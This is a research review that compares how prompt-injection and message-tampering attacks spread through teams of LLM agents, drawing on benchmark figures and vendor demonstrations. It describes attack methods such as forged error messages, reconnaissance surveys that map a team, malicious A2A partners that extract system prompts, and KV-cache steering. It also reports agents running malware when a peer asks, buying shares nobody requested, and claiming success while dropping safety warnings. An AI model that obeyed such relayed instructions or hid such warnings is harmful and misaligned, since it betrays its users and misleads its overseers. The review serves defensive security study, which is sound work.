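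*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI-26) describes a model trained to tamper with messages over several rounds. The model first reads the group's task and sets itself an overall goal. In each round, it reads the messages it has intercepted, then either picks a recipient and a smaller goal or avoids notice by doing nothing. If it picks a recipient, the attack rewrites the chosen message to serve the smaller goal, keeping the meaning and wording close to the original.

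To train the attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B, Yan and colleagues tried many sequences of steps on simulated groups, estimated how much damage each step did, and taught the model to prefer the more damaging ones. The victims ran on the larger Llama-3.1-70B and were arranged as a discussion among equals, a chain or a hierarchy. Their tasks covered programming, research and exam questions.

The attack succeeded in 72% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task and arrangement. Another copy of Llama-3.1-70B inspected the messages for tampering, and the attack's stealth scores ranged from 68% to 83%. For comparison, Yan and colleagues ran the targeted version of the interception attack from *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. That attack succeeded in 48% to 82% of attempts, with stealth scores of 30% to 49%.

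With control of a link but without the training, the attack succeeded 32% to 36% of the time across the three groups of tasks, compared with 75% to 90% for the full attack. Yan and colleagues did not compare the same trained attacker over one round and over several, so their results show the value of training more directly than the value of extra rounds.

The success rates may also overstate the attacker's control. An attempt counted as a success if the final output showed the goal that the attacking model had set. The model could choose a goal that suited the task, whereas a thief may need money to reach one particular account.

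### An outside agent that joins by protocol

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 to give agents from different companies a common way to find one another and hand over work. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that A2A is designed to keep each agent's workings private, so the agent that delegates a task, called the client, cannot see the remote agent's reasoning, tools or intermediate state.

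The attacker has to get the client to connect to a malicious agent. In one attack described in *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a company's agent searches for a partner to summarise emails, and the attacker forges a reply. A partner that has behaved well for months can also turn malicious after an update.

In a demonstration by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the request to a malicious research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its conversation with the user, and descriptions of its tools.

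In the second demonstration, the research assistant again returned a proper news summary, but it first sent extra requirements for the task. The financial assistant responded by buying 10 shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool, either from public information or from an attack like the first one.

The extra exchanges were visible in the developers' interface and in the financial assistant's log. In an ordinary chatbot, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

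Two successful demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it. The team found no flaw in A2A itself and expects similar problems with any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and remember it. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

### Control through conversation

An attacker who plants text on a web page usually has to write it before knowing what the agent will be doing when it reads it. A sender can wait. Sun and colleagues model the malicious member's choice in round *t* as

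$$
(m_t, y_t) \sim \pi_{\text{adv}}(\cdot \mid h_t),
$$

where *m* is the message, *y* is the decision that the member declares, and *h* is the history it can see, including the other agents' earlier replies. For text planted in advance, *m* stays the same whatever happens in *h*. The difference is not absolute, since someone who runs a web server can change a page between visits.

Replies also let the attacker try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 67% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, because the attacker may learn from a refusal how to improve the next attempt, or the recipient may become more cautious after refusing. A reply can also contain information that is useful for a later attack. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the first attack extracted the list of tools that an attacker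 would need for the second.

How much control an attacker has depends on its foothold. A malicious member can speak in every round and may be able to choose which agents it addresses. An attacker on a link has to wait for an honest agent to send something, and can reach only the agents at the end of that link. An outside agent can't decide when a client will call, but it can prolong the session once it is open. In the purchasing team, a captured reader could wait for the planner to mention a large invoice before reporting that the supplier had changed banks.

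Each additional altered message raises the risk of discovery. If each has a 75% chance of passing inspection, again independently, the chance that three all pass is only 42%.

### Footholds, refusals and votes

Taking control of an agent inside the system is often the hardest part of this kind of attack. An outsider can put text on a public page but has no obvious way to take over a company's internal planning agent.

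Sometimes an honest agent passes on the message instead. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, an ordinary chatbot user got the supervisor of a group of agents on Amazon's Bedrock service to pass text to a chosen specialist agent, which then created a fraudulent refund ticket. The researchers had left Bedrock's guardrail against such attacks off. Once enabled, it stopped the attacks.

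Agents that represent different people can also spread falsehoods without being compromised. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents scheduled meetings for a professor and students. The models refused direct requests to lie. But when a malicious user presented false information to an agent as fact, the agent passed it on, for example by telling another agent that a conflicting appointment had been cancelled.

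An agent that receives a message may ignore it, reword it or make it worse. *MESA* (2026) describes a way to measure this by replacing the messages on one link at a time with false information, then letting all the agents continue normally.

An agent that obeys a harmful message may still be blocked from acting on it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents messages with invalid proof of authorisation. Nemotron requested a protected action in 52% of trials and Llama in 54%, but a fixed program that checked the proofs before running the tool blocked every request. The same kind of check can let a false claim through if the attacker has compromised someone with the authority to sign it, because a valid signature doesn't make a claim true.

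The other members may also correct the attacker or outvote it. In Sun and colleagues' game, the honest agents still agreed more than four times out of five. But a majority protects the group less when one agent is much better connected than the rest. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a six-agent network in which a single attacker persuaded the central agent in the first round. By the second round, all the others had adopted the wrong answer, and the group kept it until the tenth.

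Engineers have long had voting protocols that tolerate a limited number of dishonest, or Byzantine, members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that these protocols' guarantees don't carry over to language models. The protocols assume that members behave deterministically, that others can verify their behaviour, and that the number of bad members is fixed and known. But language models' outputs vary from run to run, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and an attack can compromise more agents as it spreads. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adds that honest agents can't tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake, so a malicious agent can pass off its first few harmful messages as errors.

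### Messages that people cannot read

Some groups of agents exchange internal model states instead of text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. One agent can pass this cache to another, which continues from it. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that such handoffs work directly between agents with the same model architecture, and that earlier studies found them more accurate than text on mathematics and programming tasks. Agents running on different models need a component that translates the cache. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) examines attacks through this translator, including attacks in which the translator itself has a backdoor.

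Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt the states themselves. Their group had a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge, all running on Qwen3-4B. The researchers ran the same problems with and without a hostile text instruction, and kept those that the group solved normally but got wrong under attack. They compared the internal states from each pair of runs and extracted a direction *d* that captured the effect of the attack. Then they removed the hostile text and added the direction to the states *z* of a clean run:

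$$
z \leftarrow z + \alpha d.
$$

The number α sets the strength of the change.

The group normally scored 87% on school mathematics problems. When the researchers found the direction with a standard statistical method, changing the keys and values in a handoff reduced the score to 43–50%, depending on the handoff. Changing an agent's own internal state had less effect. The score fell to 69% for the planner and stayed at about 87% for the critic and refiner. Random changes of the same strength to the handoffs left scores of 72–90%, so disruption alone does not explain the damage.

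The altered states could also reproduce a specific mistake. In one problem about a calorie limit, both the hostile text and the altered state made the group assume that only full servings were allowed and answer 0 grams instead of the correct 48 grams.

The attacker needs enough privileged access to record internal states and change them while the system is running, for example by compromising the servers. The attack also needs tuning. The scores above come from the most damaging settings Wang and colleagues found that did not break the output, while the median score across all valid settings for the same kind of handoff attack was 81%. They tested only whether the group would fail at its task, so it is unclear whether an attacker could use this method to make an executor pay a chosen account.

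Software can monitor these messages even though people can't read them. A detector based only on normal states caught 85% of the weakest handoff attacks of this type, with false alarms on about 4% of clean runs. It caught all the handoff attacks that were four times as strong. At that strength, it missed most of the changes to agents' own states, but those changes had also done less damage.

### Is trust in a peer the cause?

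An agent might have good reasons to follow a message from another agent more readily than text on a web page. Its instructions may tell it to take orders from a planner agent, and other agents' messages are usually relevant to the task. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested ran a malicious command when a peer agent asked, and attributes this to trust between agents. The wording of the request and the recipient's role could also explain the result, because the peer sent the command plainly, without the framing used in a prompt injection, to an agent whose job included running commands.

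To measure the effect of trust in a source, an experimenter has to keep the text and the available tools the same and change only the apparent source. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) compared the same instructions in a user's message and in a tool's description. In a simple comparison, Qwen3 Next 80B was 25 percentage points more likely to follow the instructions in the tool's description, but this was because it had tools to call only in that condition. When it had the same tools in both conditions, it was 42 points less likely to follow the instructions in the tool's description than those in the user's message.

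Syed and Yasaei did not test messages from peers. A test that did could place the same text in a web page, in a message from a named colleague and in a message from no one in particular. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) would then split into two parts:

$$
\text{ASR}_{\text{peer}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{web}} = \big(\text{ASR}_{\text{peer}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{unsigned}}\big) + \big(\text{ASR}_{\text{unsigned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{web}}\big).
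$$

The first bracket measures the effect of the colleague's name, and the second measures the effect of the content arriving as a message. Only the first is evidence of trust in that colleague.

The closest existing experiment casts doubt on how much a name matters. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models questions, showed them a wrong answer repeated six times, and asked again. These are the shares of correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones:

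| Apparent source of the wrong answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| None (the model is only asked to check its answer) | 10.3% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% |
| No stated source | 66.5% |
| Unknown web page | 74.8% |
| Panel of experts | 79.4% |
| Retrieved reference | 80.4% |

Most of the effect came from the repeated answer itself. Attributing it to people did not make it more persuasive, and attributing it to an unknown web page worked better than attributing it to numbered people. These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the experiment measured answers rather than actions, so a large model with a payment tool might behave differently.

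Credentials seem to influence models more than peer status alone. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority in 13.3% of cases when its members had no stated identity, and in 23.5% when they had a safety credential. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that a group's credibility label mattered more than its structure. Zhu and colleagues studied actions instead of answers, and found that stating a message's source did not consistently make three models more likely to choose a protected action.

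How often an agent follows injected instructions also depends on where they appear, so a web page is not a fixed baseline for comparison. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, placed identical instructions in different files of a programming project. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation as in code or data files. A peer's message might therefore seem highly trusted compared with a data file but no more trusted than a project's instructions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, found that moving the same text from a tool's output to its description changed which model was more robust in 45% of model pairs, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

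## What happens when an attack enters through the environment and travels on by message?

An attack can begin on a web page and end as an order from one agent to another, even if the attacker controls no agent and doesn't tamper with any message. In the purchasing team, the false claim that a supplier has changed banks might come from an altered web page instead of a reader the attacker controls. The reader visits the page to compare prices and mentions the new account in its report, and the planner orders the executor to pay into it.

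| Step | Record of origin | Wording | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the page | The browser's log holds the web address | The attacker's own | None, since anyone can publish a page |
| The reader reports to the planner | The message names the reader | The reader's summary | That of a colleague's findings |
| The planner orders a payment | The order names the planner | A payee, an amount and an account number | That of the staff for whom the planner acts |
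| The executor pays | The bank sees the company's credentials | The same three details | The company's |

Once the reader writes its report, the team can no longer tell where the text came from, unless the reader copies the web address and the planner copies it again. A signature on the planner's order would not reveal the source, because it would show only that the planner wrote the order. Most of the attacker's wording is lost too, but this barely weakens the attack, since only the account number has to arrive intact. The request also gains authority at every step, even though no agent exceeds its role.

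### Teams that ran a stranger's code

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three open-source frameworks. A user asked a team of agents to show the contents of a file or web page. The content included a false error message claiming that the file would open only if someone ran it as a program. The agent that read the message passed it on to the orchestrator, which treated the error as an obstacle to the user's request and told the code-running agent to run the file. Outside a test, running the file would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

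The attack works because an orchestrator uses error messages and progress reports to decide which agent acts next. Triedman and colleagues call the agent that relays the false error a confused deputy, the traditional name for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

These are the success rates when a web page led the team to download the hostile file. Each figure comes from up to 60 runs.

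| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for this attack, but the three AutoGen rows average 67%, 70% and 77%. The lower averages the paper gives for AutoGen match the results for a file already on the user's computer, so the paper seems to have swapped the two sets.

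Older templates for indirect prompt injection worked in at most 1% of runs. When a user directly asked for the hostile code to be run, GPT-4o never complied and GPT-4o mini complied 6% of the time. The Gemini models complied 37% and 41% of the time, so the false error's success against them is less notable. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

Some agents noticed the danger, but the team still carried out the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing the warnings on. Information about the file's origin had been lost in a similar way.

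The comparison with older templates shows that a model's refusal to run hostile code on request is poor evidence that a team built on that model will refuse. It doesn't prove that a team is easier to hijack than a lone agent with the same tools, because the attacks differ in wording as well as route.

### An attacker who first maps the team

An attacker can use a false error message without knowing much about the team, because almost any orchestrator will try to work around an error. Reaching one particular agent several hops away is harder. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* first tested two existing attacks, which succeeded against single agents 37% to 77% of the time but never led any of three teams to a harmful act such as deleting a file. This contrast overstates the protection a team gives, because an attack on a single agent counted as a success if the agent merely clicked a malicious pop-up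 or produced a wrong answer. But in a team called LangManus, the pop-up's instruction did stop at the browsing agent, which had taken it in.

The researchers then designed an attack that begins with reconnaissance. The attacker sends ordinary-looking requests through the system's public interface, each containing a survey for every agent to fill in and pass along. The attacker uses the answers to learn the agents' roles and which agents hand work to which others. A language model merges several rounds of answers and keeps the majority version where they conflict.

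The attacker uses this map and a model of how influence weakens at each hop to choose a route from an exposed agent to a privileged one. The attacker then plants text that looks like a legitimate subtask to each agent along the route. In LangManus, the instruction passed from the browsing agent to a supervisor, then a planner, and finally a file manager, which deleted the target file. The full attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts on three frameworks, and in 85% on two applications, one for research and one for financial trading.

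Keeping a team's structure secret therefore protects the team only weakly if attackers can question its agents. In the purchasing team, a dishonest employee could question the planner and also put text on a page that the reader agent visits. A thief outside the company might only be able to put text on the page, and would have to guess the route it takes through the team.

### Do teammates who never saw the text act on it?

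In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) separately tracked each member of a team of simulated kitchen robots. The robots, controlled by GPT-4o mini, had to put food in a fridge. The researchers added a notice to one robot's observations, claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone must break them.

In a team of two, when only the robot Alice received the notice, its teammate Bob performed at least one of the harmful actions in all five runs. When only Bob received it, Alice performed none of them. In a team of three, a notice to the first robot led each of the others to harmful actions in three of five runs, while a notice to the last robot did not lead the others to any.

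This was not yet a case of one agent misleading another, because a single call to the model chooses every robot's action from one prompt that lists all the robots' observations in a fixed order. Nagaraja and colleagues explain the one-way effect by saying that the model had already chosen Alice's action when it reached Bob's notice. That is doubtful, because the model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything. The model may instead tend to give the harmful work to a robot listed later, which would also fit their data. Even when both robots received the notice, Bob performed three times as many harmful actions as Alice.

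The researchers then gave each robot its own call, containing only that robot's observations, but kept the shared planner and memory. When the notice went only to Alice, Bob performed harmful actions in none of five runs, compared with eight of ten under the shared call. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only five runs, Bob's true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

With separate calls, the attack could still spread through messages. In three of the five runs, the planner read Alice's notice and gave Bob subtasks such as breaking the mug, but Bob ignored them every time. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the main task, which was still in Bob's prompt and contradicted the subtasks.

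They then wrote 12 more elaborate notices. None of the first 11, each tried once, made Bob carry out a harmful action. The last presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food that Bob was moving. In five further runs, this story entered the shared memory every time, and Bob's stated reasons mentioned contamination in four. Bob broke the egg in only one run, 13 steps after the team had finished its proper task. A fraudulent payment order resembles the last notice more than the others, since paying invoices is the executor's job and nothing in its task contradicts the order.

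### Pivoting between protocols

Companies often connect their agents through more than one protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for reaching tools and data and A2A for handing work to other agents. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) argues that each protocol's security model is designed as if the protocol operated alone, so an attacker can enter through one, exploit the trust between the two, and gain capabilities that only the other offers. In one of its scenarios, the attack moves from MCP to A2A, where the receiving agent trusts whatever the first agent delegates.

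The term comes from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher who reported flaws to several large organisations in 2026. The repaired flaws were narrower than those described in press accounts such as Infobae's, which present them as cases of one agent passing malicious instructions to another. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the same type of weakness, server-side request forgery. Their MCP servers accepted an address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it led, so anyone who could steer the agent might reach internal systems.

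The public advisory for Google's database tool rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10, and Google credited Mohiuddin in its fix. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against an approved list, but a related tool fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin's proposal to the internet standards community, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), also analyses recurring flaws in MCP servers. These flaws let a tool act on an unchecked request, which is the last step of a pivot, but they don't show how often one agent persuades another to take the earlier steps.

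Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, considers protocol pivoting essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He is right that the text gets in the same way. Triedman and colleagues, by contrast, call their own attack distinct from indirect prompt injection, although it too relies on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

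The dispute is mostly about names, but it matters for security testing. The agent teams that Triedman and colleagues tested resisted the standard injection templates almost completely but still ran hostile code. A company that tested only for the familiar kind of prompt injection would have judged them safe.

### A pull request that reached a privileged agent

A case involving Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, is closer to the purchasing example. *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes it based on reporting by the news site Dark Reading. An outsider submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A public-facing agent with few permissions reads it and passes its conclusions to a second agent, which can approve changes and treats those conclusions as trusted internal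 information.

Each agent stayed within its own permissions. But the handoff didn't record that the text came from an outsider, and no one checked again whether the second agent should use its authority to carry out the outsider's request. The researchers told Google about the attack in early June 2026, and Google delivered fixes in July. The attack was a proof of concept, and no one has confirmed one on a working system.

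The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes a different gap in ADK and in products from Amazon and Vercel. The software that runs the tools accepted data formatted as a model's tool call without checking that a model had produced it. In several of these attacks, the model never ran. It is unclear whether the two accounts of ADK concern the same flaws, but they call for different repairs. Making an agent more sceptical might help it catch a suspicious summary from another agent, but would not stop a tool call that bypasses it.

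### Where the two pathways merge

The contamination story in the robots' shared memory was both a message and part of Bob's environment, like any note that one agent leaves for another to find. Agents that create other agents blur the distinction further. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. Some of the helpers that an OpenClaw agent creates, called child agents, start with a copy of everything in the parent's context. If parent *a* creates child *b* at time *t*₀, the child's memory *m* at that moment is

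$$
m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0}.
$$

Any malicious text in the parent's memory at *t*₀ is therefore in the child's too. The copy doesn't update itself, so if someone later removes the text from the parent, the child still has it.

To demonstrate this, Cai and colleagues told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user typed a particular word. They then had it create a child agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When a user typed that word to the child, the child read out the file. The researchers reproduced the framework's main weaknesses with models from five more vendors, but they give no success rates. They also planted the rule themselves, so the demonstration begins after an injection has succeeded.

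How malicious text passes from a parent agent to its child depends on the framework's design. Agent Zero and Hermes start each child from a prepared prompt, so malicious text passes on only if the parent includes it in that prompt.

The child agent in OpenClaw neither received the rule in a message nor encountered it in its environment. For an investigator, classifying each transfer is therefore more useful than assigning the whole attack to one pathway. If the purchasing team's planner created a child agent to handle payments, the altered web page would be an entry through the environment, the reader's report would be a message, and the child's starting context would be an inheritance. The company could preserve the record of origin at any of these transfers, but if the record were lost at one, later agents could not see the source.

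### What the attacker gains and gives up

Once an attacker's text gets into agents' messages, it can reach agents that never read outside material. The purchasing team's executor could pay the wrong account without ever reading the web. The attacker's request also gains the authority of whichever agent last restated it, although Bob's refusals show that this authority has limits. Sometimes an agent needs very little authority to do damage. Cai and colleagues got one child agent to shut down another with a plain request, even though only their parent should have been able to do so.

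The attacker loses control over the wording as agents pass the text on, because each agent that summarises it can drop or change a vital detail. The attacker can reduce this loss by leaving the exact payload in the environment and having the messages point to it. Triedman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though their experiment doesn't establish the reason. The AutoGen teams ran the hostile code in 67% to 77% of runs when it was in a separate file, but in only 19% to 22% when the web page contained both the false error and the code. Attacks also fail more often when their goals need more steps. With GPT-4o, a web page got CrewAI to run hostile code in 62% of runs, but to collect and send off a user's personal data in only 27%.

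The team's activity determines when the attack takes effect and sometimes which agent carries it out. Whoever altered the supplier's page can't know when the planner will next have an invoice to pay. In the three-robot team, Bob did most of the harmful work in some runs and Charlie did in others. In one AutoGen run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. After describing it, the team explored the folder unprompted, found one of the hostile files there and ran it.

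## Which pathway gives an attacker more control?

An attacker who can send messages inside a group of agents usually has finer control than one who plants text for the agents to find. But text is easier to plant, and it can affect far more systems. The table compares the pathways on the five questions about control, what the attacker can observe, and what access the attack needs.

| | Environment pathway | Message pathway |
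|---|---|---|
| Action | The attacker writes the payload in advance, and agents may shorten or reword it | The attacker can change the request with each message |
| Target | Whichever agents come across the material | A chosen recipient, if the foothold has a connection to it |
| Timing | When an agent reads the text or meets the trigger | When the foothold next has a chance to speak |
| Reach | Every system that reads the page or downloads the model | Usually one group, or more if honest agents pass the message on |
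| Stopping | The attacker can delete the source, but not what agents have already read or stored | The attacker can fall silent, but can't take back what agents have accepted |
| Feedback | Often none, unless the attacker runs the server or sees the result | Replies, if the foothold can see them |
| Access needed | A place to write that agents will read, or a chance to plant a backdoor | Control of a member or a link, or an outside agent that the victim connects to |

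Most of these rows have exceptions. Someone who emails an altered invoice to one company chooses the target and roughly the day, even though the attack goes through the environment. An attacker on a link between two agents can't act until an honest agent sends a message.

The table covers what an attacker can choose, but not how often those choices work. Four experiments have measured attacks through both pathways, but each also changed something else along with the pathway, such as the wording, the goal or the attacker's access. A higher success rate for one pathway therefore doesn't prove that it is more dangerous.

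### The same commands from a user, a document and a peer

The experiment with malicious commands from peer agents also tested two other routes. It covered 18 models dating from November 2024 to July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 18 ran malware on a test machine when a peer agent asked them to, 17 did when a user asked, and 15 did when the instruction came from hidden text in a document.

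These counts are high partly because of the scoring. The researchers wrote six versions of the attack, ran each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. If each run had only a 15% chance of success, a model would still have a 95% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 runs.

The detailed results allow a finer comparison. Across the 108 combinations of model and attack version, the attack worked in about 74% by user's message, 58% by document and 81% by peer's request. The peer's lead over the user is then only 7 percentage points, and it varies a great deal between models. These are the numbers of attack versions, out of six, that worked on some of them:

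| Model | User's message | Document | Peer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The peer's request made the most difference to models that usually refused the other two requests. Models that already complied with almost anything had little room to get worse, and some did slightly better.

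The last column does not measure the message pathway alone, because the attack began with hidden text in a document. An agent without command-line access read the text and asked another agent to run the command, so the attacker needed no prior access to the system. That request also differed in its wording and in the role of the agent that received it.

The order reversed when the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that could only check whether another machine was reachable. The three models tested, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still ran the malicious command when it came from a user or a document, because they copied it into the tool's input. When the request came from a peer, the receiving agent picked out the machine's address and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the peer's request worked again on all three models, so what the last agent could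 do mattered at least as much as who made the request.

### Six attacks on teams of four

*TAMAS* contains 300 attack scenarios set in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each team has four agents. The developers ran six types of attack on ten models, with 50 scenarios per type, and used several team layouts. In the three layouts from the AutoGen framework, an orchestrator assigns the work, the agents take fixed turns, or each agent chooses who goes next. These are the success rates averaged over the ten models:

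| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives false or useless answers | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

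An instruction in a tool's output succeeded less often than a single malicious agent in teams with an orchestrator, but more often in teams with fixed turns. Where the agents chose who went next, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Which attack looked stronger therefore depended on the team's layout, and it also depended on the model. In teams with an orchestrator, the tool-output attack succeeded 4% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 58% of the time with DeepSeek-R1.

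Success also means something different in each row. The tool-output attack succeeds if the team calls a malicious tool. The single bad agent succeeds if the output is misleading or the task fails, which may result from its own poor work without any influence on other agents. Collusion succeeds only if both agents carry out their parts. With an orchestrator, both did so in 4% of runs, and at least one did in 22%. Counting a run as a success when at least one agent did its part would raise the collusion rate by about as much as the gap between the tool-output attack and the single bad agent.

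The figures for bad agents are also less certain, because the language model that judged the attacks was less accurate on them. The developers compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The model scored 100% on tool-output attacks, 80% on the single bad agent and 75% on contradicting agents.

The developers also tried an agent that did nothing harmful itself and only tried to persuade the others. It never succeeded with any model, subject or layout. This attack relied on messages more than any other in the benchmark, so its failure suggests that the bad agents did much of their damage directly. The agent may also have been a weak persuader, since Yan and colleagues' trained model often succeeded by altering messages alone.

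### Different goals favour different routes

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares routes of attack across three attacker goals. Hijacking makes the team of agents do something the user didn't ask for, disruption stops it from doing its task, and exfiltration extracts confidential information. The benchmark has 1,356 test cases built from 28 attacks on six existing multi-agent systems. The researchers ran it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, with one malicious agent in each test.

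The attacker could corrupt an agent's inputs, rewrite its profile (the standing description of its role) or alter messages in transit between agents. Corrupting inputs had the highest success rate in most comparisons for hijacking and exfiltration, while rewriting the profile often worked better for disruption. Altering messages was the least consistent method, since it could be very effective for disruption but was ineffective for exfiltration.

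The purchasing team could therefore face an attacker on a link who can reliably stall payments but can't extract the bank details.

"Corrupted inputs" is a broader category than the environment pathway. It includes stored memories and tool descriptions, but also instructions, which may come from another agent. An and colleagues also tuned the attack text separately for each route. Starting from a goal, they generated variations, ran them on several systems and kept the version that scored best for harm and for resemblance to ordinary text in that position. This is a sensible way to estimate what a capable attacker could do by each route, but it can't isolate the effect of the route because the text differs too.

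Results varied widely between the systems attacked. On programming tasks with GPT-4o mini, hijacking succeeded in 20% of tests against CAMEL, 48% against AgentVerse and 100% against MetaGPT. CAMEL's low figure may reflect trouble completing tasks in general rather than resistance to attack, since it solved only 14% of the programming tasks when it wasn't being attacked.

The best agent to compromise also depended on the attacker's goal. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, compromising the critic posed the greatest risk for hijacking, the task-specifying agent for disruption, and the assistant for exfiltration. An attacker who compromises whichever agent is exposed may not control the one best suited to the goal.

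### Fourteen attacks on one financial team

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of six agents that analyses company filings. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. They wrote 50 texts for each of 14 attacks and tried them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The agents' only protection at this stage was their system prompts.

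| Where the attack enters | Attacks | Range of success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs and descriptions | 4 | 38–48% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 26–36% | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 24–32% | 28% |
| The user's input | 3 | 16–22% | 19% |

On these averages, tool attacks did 12 percentage points better than message attacks. With 200 texts in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the strongest message attack, in which a compromised agent hides instructions in its reply, did about as well as the weakest tool attack.

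User input came last here and first in *TAMAS*. Because user requests count as part of the environment, the environment pathway includes both the best and the worst results in the table above. An overall success rate for "the environment" would therefore depend mainly on how many attacks of each type a tester included.

Three features of the design make the 12-point gap hard to interpret. Each published rate is the highest of the three models' rates, which inflates them all. If three models each had a true rate of 30%, the best result from three samples of 50 would average about 35%. The researchers also rewrote texts that failed in early rounds, so a rate partly reflects how well that attack's rewriting went. Finally, the attacks hit different agents, with the poisoned document going to the retrieval agent, whose job is to take in outside text, and two of the message attacks going to the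 orchestrator.

The comparison is slightly fairer when limited to attacks on the orchestrator. The two attacks through messages succeeded 26% and 28% of the time, and the three through user input succeeded 16% to 22% of the time. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time, but they also targeted the code-running agent, and the attack texts still differed.

The two pathways may also require different levels of access. Paul and Nandy assume that the attacker controls content but none of the agents, yet their strongest message attack starts from an agent that is already compromised. If the 31% success rate leaves out the chance of compromising that agent, it covers only the second half of the attack. It would then not be comparable to the 43% for tools, where the attacker starts without control of any agent.

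### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have sent the same agent an identical payload both as a tool result and as a peer's message, with the same tools and goal. Sakib and colleagues put the same text in a tool's output and in the tool's description, and Hu and Qu changed the apparent source of a wrong answer but measured beliefs, not actions. It is therefore unknown whether an agent obeys a peer's message more readily than a tool result when all else is equal.

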